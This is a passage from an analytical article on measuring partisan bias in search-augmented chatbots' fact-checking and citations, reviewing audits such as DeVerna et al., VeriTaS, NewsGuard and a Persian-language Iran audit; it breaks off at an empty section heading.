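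DeVerna and colleagues scored the cited sites for reliability with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to assess news sites. They measured political leaning with scores based on Twitter sharing between 2011 and 2022, which run from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). The cited sites leaned left and were highly reliable, with the largest cluster at a reliability score of 100 and a leaning of −0.3, the same scores as PolitiFact. The pattern remained when they removed PolitiFact, and when they replaced NewsGuard's ratings with another set. Nearly 99% of the cited sources fell in NewsGuard's "Generally Credible" range, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

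DeVerna and colleagues say that the lean could come from the model, the search system or the information environment, for instance if accurate sites tend to have left-leaning audiences. Citations alone can't distinguish these sources, because they omit pages that the search returned but the model didn't cite. A citation average of −0.3 would suggest that the model disproportionately cited left-leaning pages if the search results averaged 0, but that it disproportionately left them out if the results averaged −0.5. Studies that log searches as well as citations can provide some of the missing information.

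Left-leaning citations do not by themselves show a partisan asymmetry in corrections. The leaning score describes a site's audience, and a site that mostly Democrats share can debunk a left-coded rumour as firmly as any other.

### What else changed when search came on

For the GPT models, turning search on also meant switching to a different model, because OpenAI offers search in separate "search preview" versions. The search versions in the study date from March 2025, while the versions without search date from November 2024 for GPT-4o and July 2024 for GPT-4o mini. Differences in training probably explain little of the 0.50 gain, since no model without search or summaries scored above 0.38. But an audit of partisan asymmetry has to detect differences of a few percentage points, which a change in training could easily produce.

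For the Gemini models, search is a setting, which makes for a better comparison. But Gemini 2.0 Flash received an extra instruction when search was on, to return only a label and a justification in a set format, because Google's interface did not then support structured output with search. Flash Thinking received this instruction whether search was on or off, so its small drop, from 0.29 to 0.25, is the only one of the four results in which only the search setting changed.

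It is unclear how often Gemini searched. With search on, Flash gave a web address in 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking gave none. DeVerna and colleagues think Gemini's results were weak probably because it had difficulty retrieving useful citations. The models may rarely have searched, or they may have searched and left out the links, perhaps because the instruction allowed only the label and justification. More than a third of the GPT search models' answers also had no link.

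When search is available but may not run, an on/off test measures the effect of *offering* search. Suppose search raises the correction rate by 10 points whenever it runs, for both sides' claims. If the model searches for 80% of right-coded claims and 40% of left-coded ones, offering search adds 8 points on the right and 4 on the left. The asymmetry grows by 4 points even though search raised correction rates equally when it ran. Researchers could detect the difference in search rates from a log of search calls, but might miss it if they only counted links.

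The larger problem is that PolitiFact had already published a verdict on every claim in the test. A model that finds the verdict can copy it without weighing any evidence, and the scoring encourages copying because it is hard to guess whether PolitiFact chose "False" or "Pants on Fire". Ordinary search tools can also return published verdicts. *Althea* (2026) compared several of these tools on ten claims. For a claim about a house sale and the Obamas, one tool simply displayed Snopes's "False" rating and summary.

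Copying a good fact-check serves the user well, but it makes a slant in the model harder to detect. If a chatbot repeats PolitiFact's ratings, any partisan asymmetry in its answers will mostly reflect which claims PolitiFact checked and how easily the search engine finds the articles. The same chatbot could treat the two sides differently when a rumour is a few hours old and nobody has rated it. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, which they list as a limitation.

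The summaries made copying easier still, because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The matching summary was among the six supplied for 98% of claims, so a model could score well by finding it and repeating its label. The smallest Llama model still reached only 0.38 with six summaries. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. The results support this when the information includes the answer, but they show much less about how the models would weigh evidence with the verdict removed.

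### How to measure partisan asymmetry with the same data

The appendix gives results by year for all the models and by label for the best and worst, but none by party. However, DeVerna and colleagues have released their data and code, and another team could use them to calculate partisan asymmetry without running the models again:

1. Take the 2,752 claims that PolitiFact rated False or Pants on fire.
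2. Ask coders who haven't seen the models' answers to mark each claim as left-coded, right-coded or neither. The speaker's party isn't enough, because politicians attack members of their own party, and many claims come from sources that PolitiFact lists only as "Facebook posts" or "Viral image".
3. Count answers of False and Pants on fire as corrections, and report Mostly false, Half true and "not enough information" separately.
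4. Calculate the correction rates on each side with search off and on, using the same claims, and compare the two asymmetries.
5. Check the 1,549 claims that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly true, to see whether the model wrongly rejects one side's true claims more often.

The last step matters because a model that rejected everything Republicans said would have a perfect correction rate on their false claims.

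The sample is probably large enough. If coders marked 1,500 of the false claims as right-coded and 600 as left-coded, the comparison would be about as precise as one with 860 claims per side. By the earlier calculation, an audit that reuses its claims needs about 440 per side to detect a 6-point change when correction rates are near 85%, and about 870 when they are near 50%, where sampling error is greatest.

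The speaker's name in the prompt would still confound the result, because a model could infer a likely verdict from the name alone. The asymmetry would then reflect the model's response to the speaker as well as to the claim. Looking only at anonymous social-media posts would give a partial check, but a proper one requires rerunning the models without names. PolitiFact's choice of claims would also affect the result.

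### Tests with newer models

DeVerna and colleagues published their study in the conference proceedings *Findings of ACL* in July 2026, but the models they tested date from early 2025 or before. In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their test avoids two of the problems above. They ran each model with and without search, so turning search on or off did not also change the model. Their search tool also removed pages dated after the claim, which should exclude any fact-check of that claim if the dates are right.

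The main test used 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, all later than the models' training data. Half were true and half were false or misleading, and most came with images or video. The models rated each claim from −1 to +1, and the score is the mean squared error. A perfect set of ratings scores 0, while answering "not enough information" every time scores about 1. Rating a false claim as certainly true, or the reverse, gives a squared error of 4 for that claim.

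| Mean squared error | All claims, search off | All claims, search on | False or misleading claims, search off | False or misleading claims, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 0.337 | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 0.049 | 0.132 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.675 | 0.360 | 0.290 | 0.438 |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 0.247 | 0.333 |

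Search reduced the overall error for seven of the eight models, including both newer Gemini models, so the drop that DeVerna and colleagues found for Gemini 2.0 doesn't apply to Gemini in general. The exception was GPT-4o. Its share of correct verdicts on a three-way scale rose from 45% to 60%, but its squared error didn't improve, which suggests that some of its wrong answers became more confident. In the PolitiFact test, search had raised GPT-4o's share of correct labels from 27% to 77%. We would expect the smaller gain here if looking up ratings explained much of the earlier one, but this isn't proof, because the search tool, the languages and the type of claim also differed.

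The error on false and misleading claims alone rose with search for five of the eight models. Without search, many of the models tended to rate claims as false whether they were or not. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error without search was 0.049 on false claims but 1.210 on true ones. Search weakened the model's tendency to rate claims as false, and its error on true claims fell to 0.643. An auditor who tested only false claims would have concluded that search made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse.

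The benefit of search also depends on a claim's age. Rothermel and colleagues also tested 2,500 claims dating from 2020 to early 2026, on which search reduced Opus 4.6's error only from 0.363 to 0.305. Across the models, the error without search rose from about 0.6 for claims made before training ended to more than 0.8 for later ones. Search therefore has more room to reduce error on recent claims, which matters when one side's claims are newer than the other's.

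These results describe models connected to a shared Google-based tool, and commercial chatbots with native search may behave differently. Rothermel and colleagues break the results down by medium, language and truth, but not by politics. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an on/off comparison that separates left-coded from right-coded claims. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) do consider politics in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, but they consider the politics of the models. They conclude that such models could correct false information on a large scale but also taint true information.

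### Chatbots before and after they gained search

NewsGuard, whose ratings DeVerna and colleagues used, also audits chatbots directly. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to real-time web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but drew on unreliable sites, some of them part of Russian disinformation campaigns.

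The audit tested ten false claims with three prompts each: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Responses that neither repeated the claim nor declined to answer counted as debunks, and their share rose from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard (2025) reports the same change as a fall in its "broader fail rate", which includes refusals, from 49% to 35%. The chatbots repeated false claims nearly twice as often, but they also corrected them more often. Among the prompts they answered, the share of responses with false information rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%.

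There is direct evidence that bad sources caused some of the errors. A Russian influence operation fabricated a claim that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. When a prompt asked whether he had, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and Perplexity cited social-media posts as its evidence, The Decoder reported.

But the year-on-year comparison has no control group, and search was not the only thing that changed. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) pointed out that the companies had also updated their chatbots to answer prompts they would previously have declined. A chatbot that stops refusing will make more errors and more corrections even if its sources stay the same. The companies also released new models during the year. Perplexity had offered web search since its launch in 2022, so the arrival of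 search does not easily explain why it debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated 47% of them a year later.

The claims also changed between audits. NewsGuard (2025) took those for its June 2025 audit from that month's news, including the Israel-Iran war and a US budget bill, and some months' rumours are harder to debunk than others. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time and debunked them 75% of the time. The rise in repeated claims to 35% by August is almost as large as the 17-point rise over the whole year. July's audit included one more chatbot, which could account for only a small part of the difference. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time in January 2026.

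None of these published rates separates left-coded claims from right-coded ones. If the chatbots had been refusing questions about one side's rumours more often than the other's, the end of refusals could by itself have changed the partisan asymmetry.

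## Evidence from giving every model the same search index

For *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian* (2026), the research group Gazzetta and the Persian fact-checking outlet Factnameh asked five chatbots political questions about Iran with web search on. They concluded that the chatbots had distinct characters and that ChatGPT and Claude "resist" the political slant of a question, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral "mirror" it. They nicknamed DeepSeek the jukebox because it seemed to switch between ready-made sets of sources depending on the wording.

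Part of the behavior the researchers had described came from a search engine. They had reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and had left its search settings at their defaults. With those settings, OpenRouter uses native search for some companies' models and sends searches for the rest, including DeepSeek and Mistral, to Exa, a US search index. The researchers discovered this only after publishing, as they explain in Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* (2026). OpenRouter's *Web Search* documentation described the substitution by April 2026, but developers would have had trouble spotting it in the answers because OpenRouter converts citations from every search engine into the same format.

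The error may have affected a third model, Gemini. The April documentation lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI as the companies with native search, but not Google. The original data date from December 2025, according to Gazzetta's *AIdas in action*, so Gemini's searches probably went to Exa too. The January figures fit this explanation. Media run by Iranian exiles scored 17% to 20% among the sources of Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral, against 7% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude, and BBC Persian was the most-used source for the same three models. If all three used Exa, the split between "resisting" and "mirroring" models matched the split between native search and Exa, so the data could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the search tool.

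### The corrected audit

Gazzetta took down the January report and an April follow-up, and ran the study again in August 2026 with the same 48 prompts. Thirty-six are in Persian and cover six topics, such as the 2022 protests and the nuclear programme. Each topic has six prompts: a neutral question, a question about the future, two leading questions (one in the Iranian state's vocabulary and one in the opposition's), and two requests to verify a claim, one from each side. The other 12 prompts repeat the neutral questions and the questions about the future in English.

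GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) answered with native search. These five models answered again with Exa, joined by two more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. DeepSeek's developer interface offers no web search, so it had no native system to test. A script sent each prompt to each model twice under each condition, all on one day, producing 1,152 answers.

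Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the answers without being told which model wrote them. It gave 0 to a refusal, 1 to an answer that followed the Iranian state's narrative, 2 to a balanced answer, and 3 to an answer that challenged that narrative.

Models that share a fixed index usually write their own queries, but the models on Exa in this audit probably did not. OpenRouter has offered web search as a tool, which the model can call when it chooses with its own query, and as a plugin, which with Exa runs a single search on the user's question before the model starts to answer. Gazzetta reports that the native setting produced an error if native search was unavailable. OpenRouter documents that behaviour for the plugin, whereas the tool, according to a June 2026 version of its *Web Search* guide, fell back to Exa with a warning. If Gazzetta used the plugin, the seven models on Exa received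 nearly the same pages for each prompt, and the condition was closer to a fixed document set than to a shared search engine.

By default, the plugin also adds an instruction for the model to incorporate and cite the search results. A similar instruction may have made models follow their documents more closely in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, and this one could have had the same effect.

### Results with native search and with Exa

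| | Native search, five models | Exa, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, lowest to highest | 2.42 to 2.61 | 2.42 to 2.50 |
| Gap between opposition and state wording | 0.67 to 1.08 | up to 1.5 |
| Overlap in cited domains between two runs | 13% to 31% | 78% to 88% |
| Citations to outlets funded by foreign governments | 7% to 10% | 31% to 33% |

With native search, Claude (2.61) and Grok (2.58) challenged the state's narrative most, and Kimi (2.45) and Gemini (2.42) least. When all the models used Exa, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from about 0.20 points to 0.08.

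The second row of the table gives the mean score for leading questions in the opposition's vocabulary minus the mean for those in the state's vocabulary. A larger gap means the answers followed the user's wording more. With native search, Claude had the smallest gap and Kimi the largest. With Exa, the gap grew for every model except GPT and reached 1.5 points for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen.

Gazzetta describes state-aligned answers as rare, at 88 out of 1,152 (7.6%), but 63 of them came from leading questions that used the state's vocabulary. The design produces 144 answers to such questions (six prompts, two runs and 12 combinations of model and search), so about 44% of those answers followed the state's narrative, compared with 2.5% of all other answers. No model refused a question.

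The models' sources differed far more with native search than with Exa. With native search, two-thirds of GPT's citations went to international organisations, NGOs and academic sources, while Claude cited exile media most and Grok relied heavily on English Wikipedia. With Exa, all seven models cited much the same outlets, led by BBC Persian with 686 citations and Iran International with 247.

Models did not always use search when it was available. Gemini's native search ran on 21% of the Persian prompts and 54% of the English ones. Kimi used search for 84 of its 96 answers, but Moonshot's interface does not provide the page addresses, so Gazzetta could score Kimi's answers but not analyse its native sources.

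Between 4% and 21% of prompts received a different score on the second run, depending on the model and the search system. The original study ran each prompt only once, so some differences that looked like stable traits could have been due to chance, even if every search had gone to the intended engine.

### How much of the models' character came from search

Gazzetta concludes that the search layer explains much of what it earlier called the models' personalities. Its main evidence is that the range of mean scores fell from 0.20 to 0.08.

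The two ranges cover different sets of models, but they can still be compared. All five models with native search are also among the seven on Exa, and removing models from a set can't widen its range, so the range for those five on Exa is at most 0.08.

Chance is a more serious problem. If every score that changed between runs moved by one point, the mean over 96 answers would have a standard error of about 0.01 to 0.03, and seven models with no real differences would typically span 0.04 to 0.09 points. The range on Exa is no larger than that. With native search, five identical models would typically span 0.03 to 0.08 points, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain the observed range of 0.20.

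But that calculation covers only reruns of these 48 prompts. The two ranges differ by 0.12 points, and one model scoring a point higher on six prompts in both runs would be enough to produce that difference. Each model's score changed on two to ten prompts between runs. Each topic supplies eight prompts, so the whole effect could come from something unusual in how one model answers questions about a single topic, such as the hijab.

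A paired test would help settle this. The analyst would compare the answers of the five models that appear in both conditions to the same prompts, then swap the "native" and "Exa" labels at random, topic by topic, to see how often chance alone produces so large a drop in the range. With six topics there are only 64 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.016. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models answer information-seeking questions, used a simpler paired test to compare answers with search on and off. That test counts only the prompts on which the two conditions led to different outcomes, and corrects for testing three models. Gazzetta archived every raw response and could run either kind of test without collecting new data.

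The results on loaded wording suggest a different conclusion from the averages. The January report characterized models by whether they follow the slant of a question, which the mean score barely measures. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 2.0 on state-worded questions and 2.5 on opposition-worded ones has the same 2.25 average as one that scores 1.5 and 3.0, but the gap is 0.5 points for the first and 1.5 for the second.

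Something similar seems to have happened on Exa, where sharing an index increased the differences between models in the wording gap, the trait that the January report was about. Gazzetta reports that the gap varied threefold across models there. Gemini had the largest, at 1.5, so the smallest must have been about 0.5. That was almost certainly GPT's, since every other model tested with native search had a gap of at least 0.67 there and a larger one on Exa. The range across the five models was therefore about 1.0 on Exa, compared with 0.41 with native search.

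Each gap compares only 12 answers with another 12, so a one-point change in a single answer moves it by 0.08. Five such changes would close the distance between Claude and Kimi with native search. The difference between about 0.5 and 1.5 on Exa is harder to dismiss, although it comes from only six topics. If it is real, models and search systems interact, as in the invented table for P and Q.

The wider gaps on Exa may also be due more to how the question reached the index than to the index itself. Gazzetta's explanation is that state vocabulary retrieves pages that use state vocabulary, and the models follow those pages. The plugin would send the user's loaded words straight to Exa, whereas a model using native search can replace "Iran's enemies exploited" with neutral terms before it searches. The same index might produce smaller gaps if the models wrote the queries.

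Native search changes several other things at once. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), a study of when models decide to search, tested five commercial models with their companies' own tools and describes the result as a comparison between products, not between models in isolation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that identical prompts led to very different numbers of pages and different favourite websites across companies' systems. Gemini was an extreme case in the Persian audit, searching on about 29% of the 48 prompts, so its "native search" score mostly reflects parametric knowledge. Gazzetta treats whether a search runs as a choice about infrastructure, but the model usually decides. If that decision counts as model behaviour, some of the difference between Gemini and Claude is due to the model.

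The scores also changed little, even though the sources changed a lot. The share of citations going to outlets funded by foreign governments was three to four times as high on Exa, yet Claude's mean fell by only 0.11 points, and all the other means stayed between 2.42 and 2.58. The retrieved pages affect which outlets users see, but their effect on the average framing of an answer looks much smaller, at least on a scale where only three values were used.

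Gazzetta's narrower corrections are better supported. Its claims about DeepSeek's and Mistral's own search systems had no basis, because the study did not examine such systems.

### What a shared index can't reveal

The audit compares models with one another, so it does not measure any slant that they all share or that comes from Exa itself. For example, seven models could get identical scores even if the index contained only one side's media.

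Exa gave every model the same material, but that material was not balanced between the two sides. Almost a third of each model's citations went to outlets funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian and Radio Farda, while Iranian state, para-state and licensed domestic sources together supplied less than 16%. This imbalance doesn't show that the cited reports were wrong, but it means that the results on Exa do not measure model bias as defined earlier.

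US audits would face the same difficulty. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) rated the political leaning of the websites that search engines and search-augmented chatbots returned, on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The average was below zero for every system tested, so an auditor who compared those systems only with one another would miss the shared leftward lean. The choice of engine also matters. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found significant differences between engines in the slant of the news sources they returned, with Google tending towards centrist ones. Using two or more shared indexes would at least show whether an audit's conclusions depend on the choice of engine.

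### The score and the judge

The audit's score measures how an answer is framed, not whether it corrects a false claim. Because the scale runs in one direction, an answer that repeats a false accusation against the Iranian government could score 3, the same as one that correctly rebuts government propaganda. The score also doesn't measure US partisanship, because opposition to the Iranian state doesn't correspond to either side of US politics.

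The requests to verify claims come closest to testing whether models correct false ones. The 12 requests in Persian produced 288 answers across all the models and conditions. Gazzetta reports that these requests produced more balanced answers than leading questions did, but a balanced answer to a false claim doesn't correct it. Researchers could use the archived answers to count how often each model rejected the false claims, after establishing which claims are false, but six claims per side would be far too few to measure an asymmetry.

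Sources may also affect the score directly. Under the rubric in the January report, heavy reliance on state outlets counts towards a score of 1, and reliance on exile media, international media and NGOs counts towards a 3. Gazzetta says it reused the original rubric. If the judge applied those criteria, changing the index could change a score even when the wording of the answer stayed the same, which would make search look more influential than it was.

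The judge is a Claude model, and Claude was one of the models it scored. Even with the names hidden, the judge might give higher scores to answers written in a style like its own. Gazzetta points out that Claude's mean of 2.50 on Exa was within the range of the others, but it was at the top of that range, and Claude also came first with native search. Favouritism towards Claude can't explain the main result, because removing Claude still leaves a gap of 0.16 points between Grok and Gemini with native search.

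Other errors by the judge would be harder to find. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output each time, so its scores should be nearly repeatable, but they could still be wrong. If it tends to treat criticism of the Iranian state as balance, every mean score is too low, and comparing the models would not reveal the error. Gazzetta says it had no capacity for a second human scorer.

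Having a second model from another company score the answers is a cheap partial check on the first judge. *Follow the Entities* (2026), a study of methods for searching document collections, replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and compared the two resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 1.00 on three of the five measures, 0.83 on another, and only 0.47 on a measure of how much relevant material the search had found. Agreement between judges therefore depends on what they are judging, and political framing would need its own test. According to Gazzetta, the whole audit cost a few hundred dollars and judging accounted for a few per cent of that, so a second judge would add very little. Two models trained on similar text could still share a bias, so human scores for a sample of answers would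 be more informative.

The audit has not been peer-reviewed. Gazzetta published it on its own website and offers the data-collection and scoring code on request.

### Other tests with shared search engines

No published political audit appears to test several models on each of several shared indexes. Accuracy tests come closer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, gives every model the same search engine, Brave, so that comparisons don't depend on the tool. The models still choose when to search. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with fewer searches than other top models, while the Grok models searched most. Gemini 2.0 Flash grades all the answers, including those from Gemini models, which raises the same concern as in the Persian audit.

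OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* results from 2026 cross four models with three shared engines, on questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. These are the percentages of correct answers when a model could take up to 25 search turns:

| Correct answers | Exa | Parallel | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.2% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.8% | 77.9% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
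| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.4% | 69.1% | 77.0% |

When all the models used Exa, the best still scored nearly 15 points higher than the worst. The effect of switching engines also depended on the model. Moving from Exa to Parallel raised Opus 5's score by 4 points and lowered Luna's by 12. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.8% with both OpenAI's native search and Exa, so a company's own search system isn't necessarily a better match for its model. Some combinations of model and engine were tested on only about 100 questions, so their scores have a margin of error of roughly 8 or 9 points either way. OpenRouter also sells access to the engines it is comparing.

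In the same tests, Opus 5 got only 12% right with Exa and 11% with Perplexity when OpenRouter's plugin ran a single search before the model began to answer, though its reasoning setting was lower than in the table. When models can't choose their queries or search again, differences in how they search have little chance to affect their scores. If the Persian audit used the plugin, this may be one reason its seven averages were so close.

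Search engines can also return different evidence even when agents using them are about equally accurate. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026), agents using Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl answered 25, 25 and 26 of 100 hard questions correctly. Yet the first search returned text supporting the right answer for 24% of questions with Brave, 12% with Tavily and 9% with Firecrawl. An audit of political claims that reported only correction rates could miss an equally large difference in the evidence each engine supplied for each side.

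A live index also changes, so nobody can now reproduce the conditions of August 2026 exactly. Some researchers have solved this by saving the pages. Bosse (2025) and seven co-authors built Deep Research Bench, in which models search a large frozen set of web pages, and found that the models performed about as well there as on the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) uses a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Expanding it to almost 10 million did not change which search methods and models performed best. Both projects measure accuracy, but an auditor could fill a frozen collection with pages about left-coded and right-coded rumours and let every model search it in its own way.

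The cost of such an audit would be modest. Testing the earlier estimate of 500 false claims per side on two models with two indexes would require 4,000 answers, about three and a half times as many as Gazzetta collected in a day. Finding 500 comparable false claims on each side would be much harder than paying for the searches.

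## Evidence from giving models documents chosen by the researcher

Giving every model the same documents removes live search from the test, so an auditor can change one feature at a time, such as the outlet's name or the text's slant. If the answers then differ more than they do between identical runs, the changed feature is the cause. DeVerna and colleagues' study came close to this design by giving models curated PolitiFact summaries.

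No published experiment of this kind appears to compare how often models correct left-coded and right-coded false claims. Existing experiments measure things such as which document a model cites, what it adds to a document, and how often it accepts a document that contradicts its training.

### The outlet's name

In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models cite one political side's media more often. They built the AllSides-2024 dataset from AllSides, a site that rates the politics of US news outlets. The dataset covers 1,340 news stories from 2024, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a question that both articles could answer. Human raters checked 50 pairs and found the two articles equally relevant 94% of the time.

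Each model read the question and both passages, which averaged about 90 words, and had to cite exactly one of them. Dai and colleagues ran every question with the passages in both orders. Their score is the number of left-leaning citations minus the number of right-leaning ones, as a percentage of the total, so a score of 10 means 55% of citations were left-leaning and 45% were right-leaning. They then repeated the test with the outlets' names removed, and again with the names swapped but the text unchanged.

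One pair of articles, from CNN Business and Fox Business, reported the same US jobs figures. GPT-4o cited the CNN article when both carried their real outlet names, but cited the Fox article when the names were removed. It also cited the Fox article when the names were swapped, so that the Fox article carried CNN's name.

| Citation score (positive = left) | Real names | No names | Swapped names | Part due to name | Part due to text |
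|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. The name and the text shift the score in the same direction with the real names, and in opposite directions after the swap. Half the difference between those two scores is therefore the name's effect, and half their sum is the text's effect. The text's effect should match the score with no names, and it does to within a point for every model.

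The claim in the paper's title holds for four of the five models, but for GPT-4o, the text accounted for more of the lean than the name did. The text's effect may not be political, since the left-leaning articles may have answered GPT-4o's questions a little more directly.

The models could usually identify an outlet's politics from its name. GPT-4o classified outlets as left or right correctly 99.8% of the time from the name alone, but only 63.6% of the time from an article's text alone, where guessing would score 50%. The other models scored 81% to 98% from the name and 54% to 59% from the text. The comparison favours the name because the correct answer was AllSides' rating of the outlet, not the article. For example, a right-leaning outlet's plain report of the jobs figures counted as right-leaning, though no reader could have told that from the text.

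This preference comes from the model. Every model received one article from each side, so only the model's choice could tilt the citations. When Dai and colleagues had six standard retrievers rank the same pairs with the real names showing, the scores ranged only from −2.8 to +1.6. An auditor who saw only the links would find a 55–45 split and might wrongly blame the index.

The preference is too small to explain a strong lean in citations by itself. If a search returned equal numbers of pages from the two extremes of the −1 to +1 leaning scale that DeVerna and colleagues used, the citations of a model with GPT-4o's preference would average about −0.09. But the effect could be larger in a real product, because a chatbot choosing among 20 pages can be more selective than one choosing between two.

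When the prompt told models to keep their answers and citations unbiased, their leftward lean grew in nearly all cases. The slant of the question mattered more than the names. GPT-4o scored 24.4 on questions written from the left-leaning article alone and −6.7 on those written from the right-leaning one, though a question based on one article will naturally match that article better.

All of these results concern citations, not corrections.

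### The slant of the text

On questions of opinion, the answers from Kim and colleagues' systems shifted with the slant of the documents they were given. Models also add material that is not in their documents, and *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) measured which way those additions lean. The researchers took 21,727 US political news articles from 2012 to 2022, had Llama 3 8B write one neutral question about each, and asked four models to answer from the article alone. A separate program then marked every sentence in the answers that the article did not support.

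GPT-4o mini produced the fewest unsupported sentences (7.8%) and DeepSeek 7B the most (21.3%), with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B at about 14%. The article's political leaning made little difference to these rates. The three open models' rates were 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points higher for left-leaning articles than for right-leaning ones, and GPT-4o mini showed no real difference.

The political direction of the unsupported sentences was much more lopsided. A classifier trained to tell left-leaning articles from right-leaning ones labelled 67.5% of these sentences as left-leaning, and 63.2% even when the article leaned right. They therefore tended to lean left whichever way the article leaned, so they usually went against the slant of right-leaning articles and matched that of left-leaning ones.

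How much of this drift is real depends on the classifier. On whole articles, it was right 74% of the time and labelled 53% of a balanced test set left-leaning, which is only a mild tilt. Wang and colleagues argue that random errors would pull the result towards 50%, making their estimate conservative. But they tested the classifier on articles and used it on single sentences, many of which probably have no political leaning, and it had to label each one left or right. If it tends to label such sentences left, some of the drift is measurement error.

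The published figures imply that the classifier called about 70% of the unsupported sentences left-leaning in answers based on left-leaning articles, only 7 points more than in answers based on right-leaning ones. On whole articles, the gap was 47 points. Either the models' additions have little to do with the slant of what they just read, or the classifier can barely detect slant in single sentences. Running the classifier on the *supported* sentences from the same answers would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. If the classifier also called two-thirds of those left-leaning, most of the apparent drift would disappear.

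Wang and colleagues also measured how uncertain the three open models were about each next word. Uncertainty was about twice as high in unsupported sentences as in supported ones, which is consistent with models guessing when the article doesn't give them the answer. For DeepSeek and Llama, but not Mistral, the guesses were more likely to lean left as uncertainty rose. A model's own slant could therefore affect its answer more when a debunking is thin or badly extracted than when it is thorough.

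Two studies of COVID-19 treatments examine how much of a document's slant carries over into a model's answer. *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues, 2026) started with about 1,100 academic articles. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed accepted medical standards. A statistical analysis of which words occur together identified three dimensions, each with two poles. On one of these dimensions, articles at one pole endorse disputed drugs, while those at the other discuss the pandemic's effects on mental health.

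Four models answered questions with and without passages from the matching pole. The researchers scored how similar each set of answers was to that pole's texts, with 1 as the maximum. Averaged over the models, similarity in meaning was higher with the passages for five of the six poles. It rose from 0.80 to 0.87 for the pole endorsing disputed drugs and stayed at 0.78 for the pole about research ethics.

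These increases are hard to interpret as a change of position. The models were instructed to use only the supplied passages, so some increase was almost guaranteed. An answer that quotes a pro-hydroxychloroquine article in order to rebut it would also score as similar to that article. And the poles do not correspond to left and right, so the study can't show whether one political side's documents have more influence.

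The most useful result for fact-checking came from a test that used instructions but no documents. The researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash about hydroxychloroquine combined with the antibiotic azithromycin, and its response was that clinical trials had found no benefit. They then described the vocabulary and outlook of the articles endorsing disputed drugs and told the model to reflect them. Its new response called the combination promising.

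In a follow-up, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature, which controls how random the models' wording is. Documents raised similarity at all five temperatures. Qwen 2.5 followed the documents most closely and GPT-4o mini least. Telling GPT-4o mini to stay neutral reduced the similarity, whereas similar instructions increased the lean in Dai and colleagues' test. Auditors therefore can't assume that asking for neutrality affects wording and citations in the same way.

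### Documents that contradict the model

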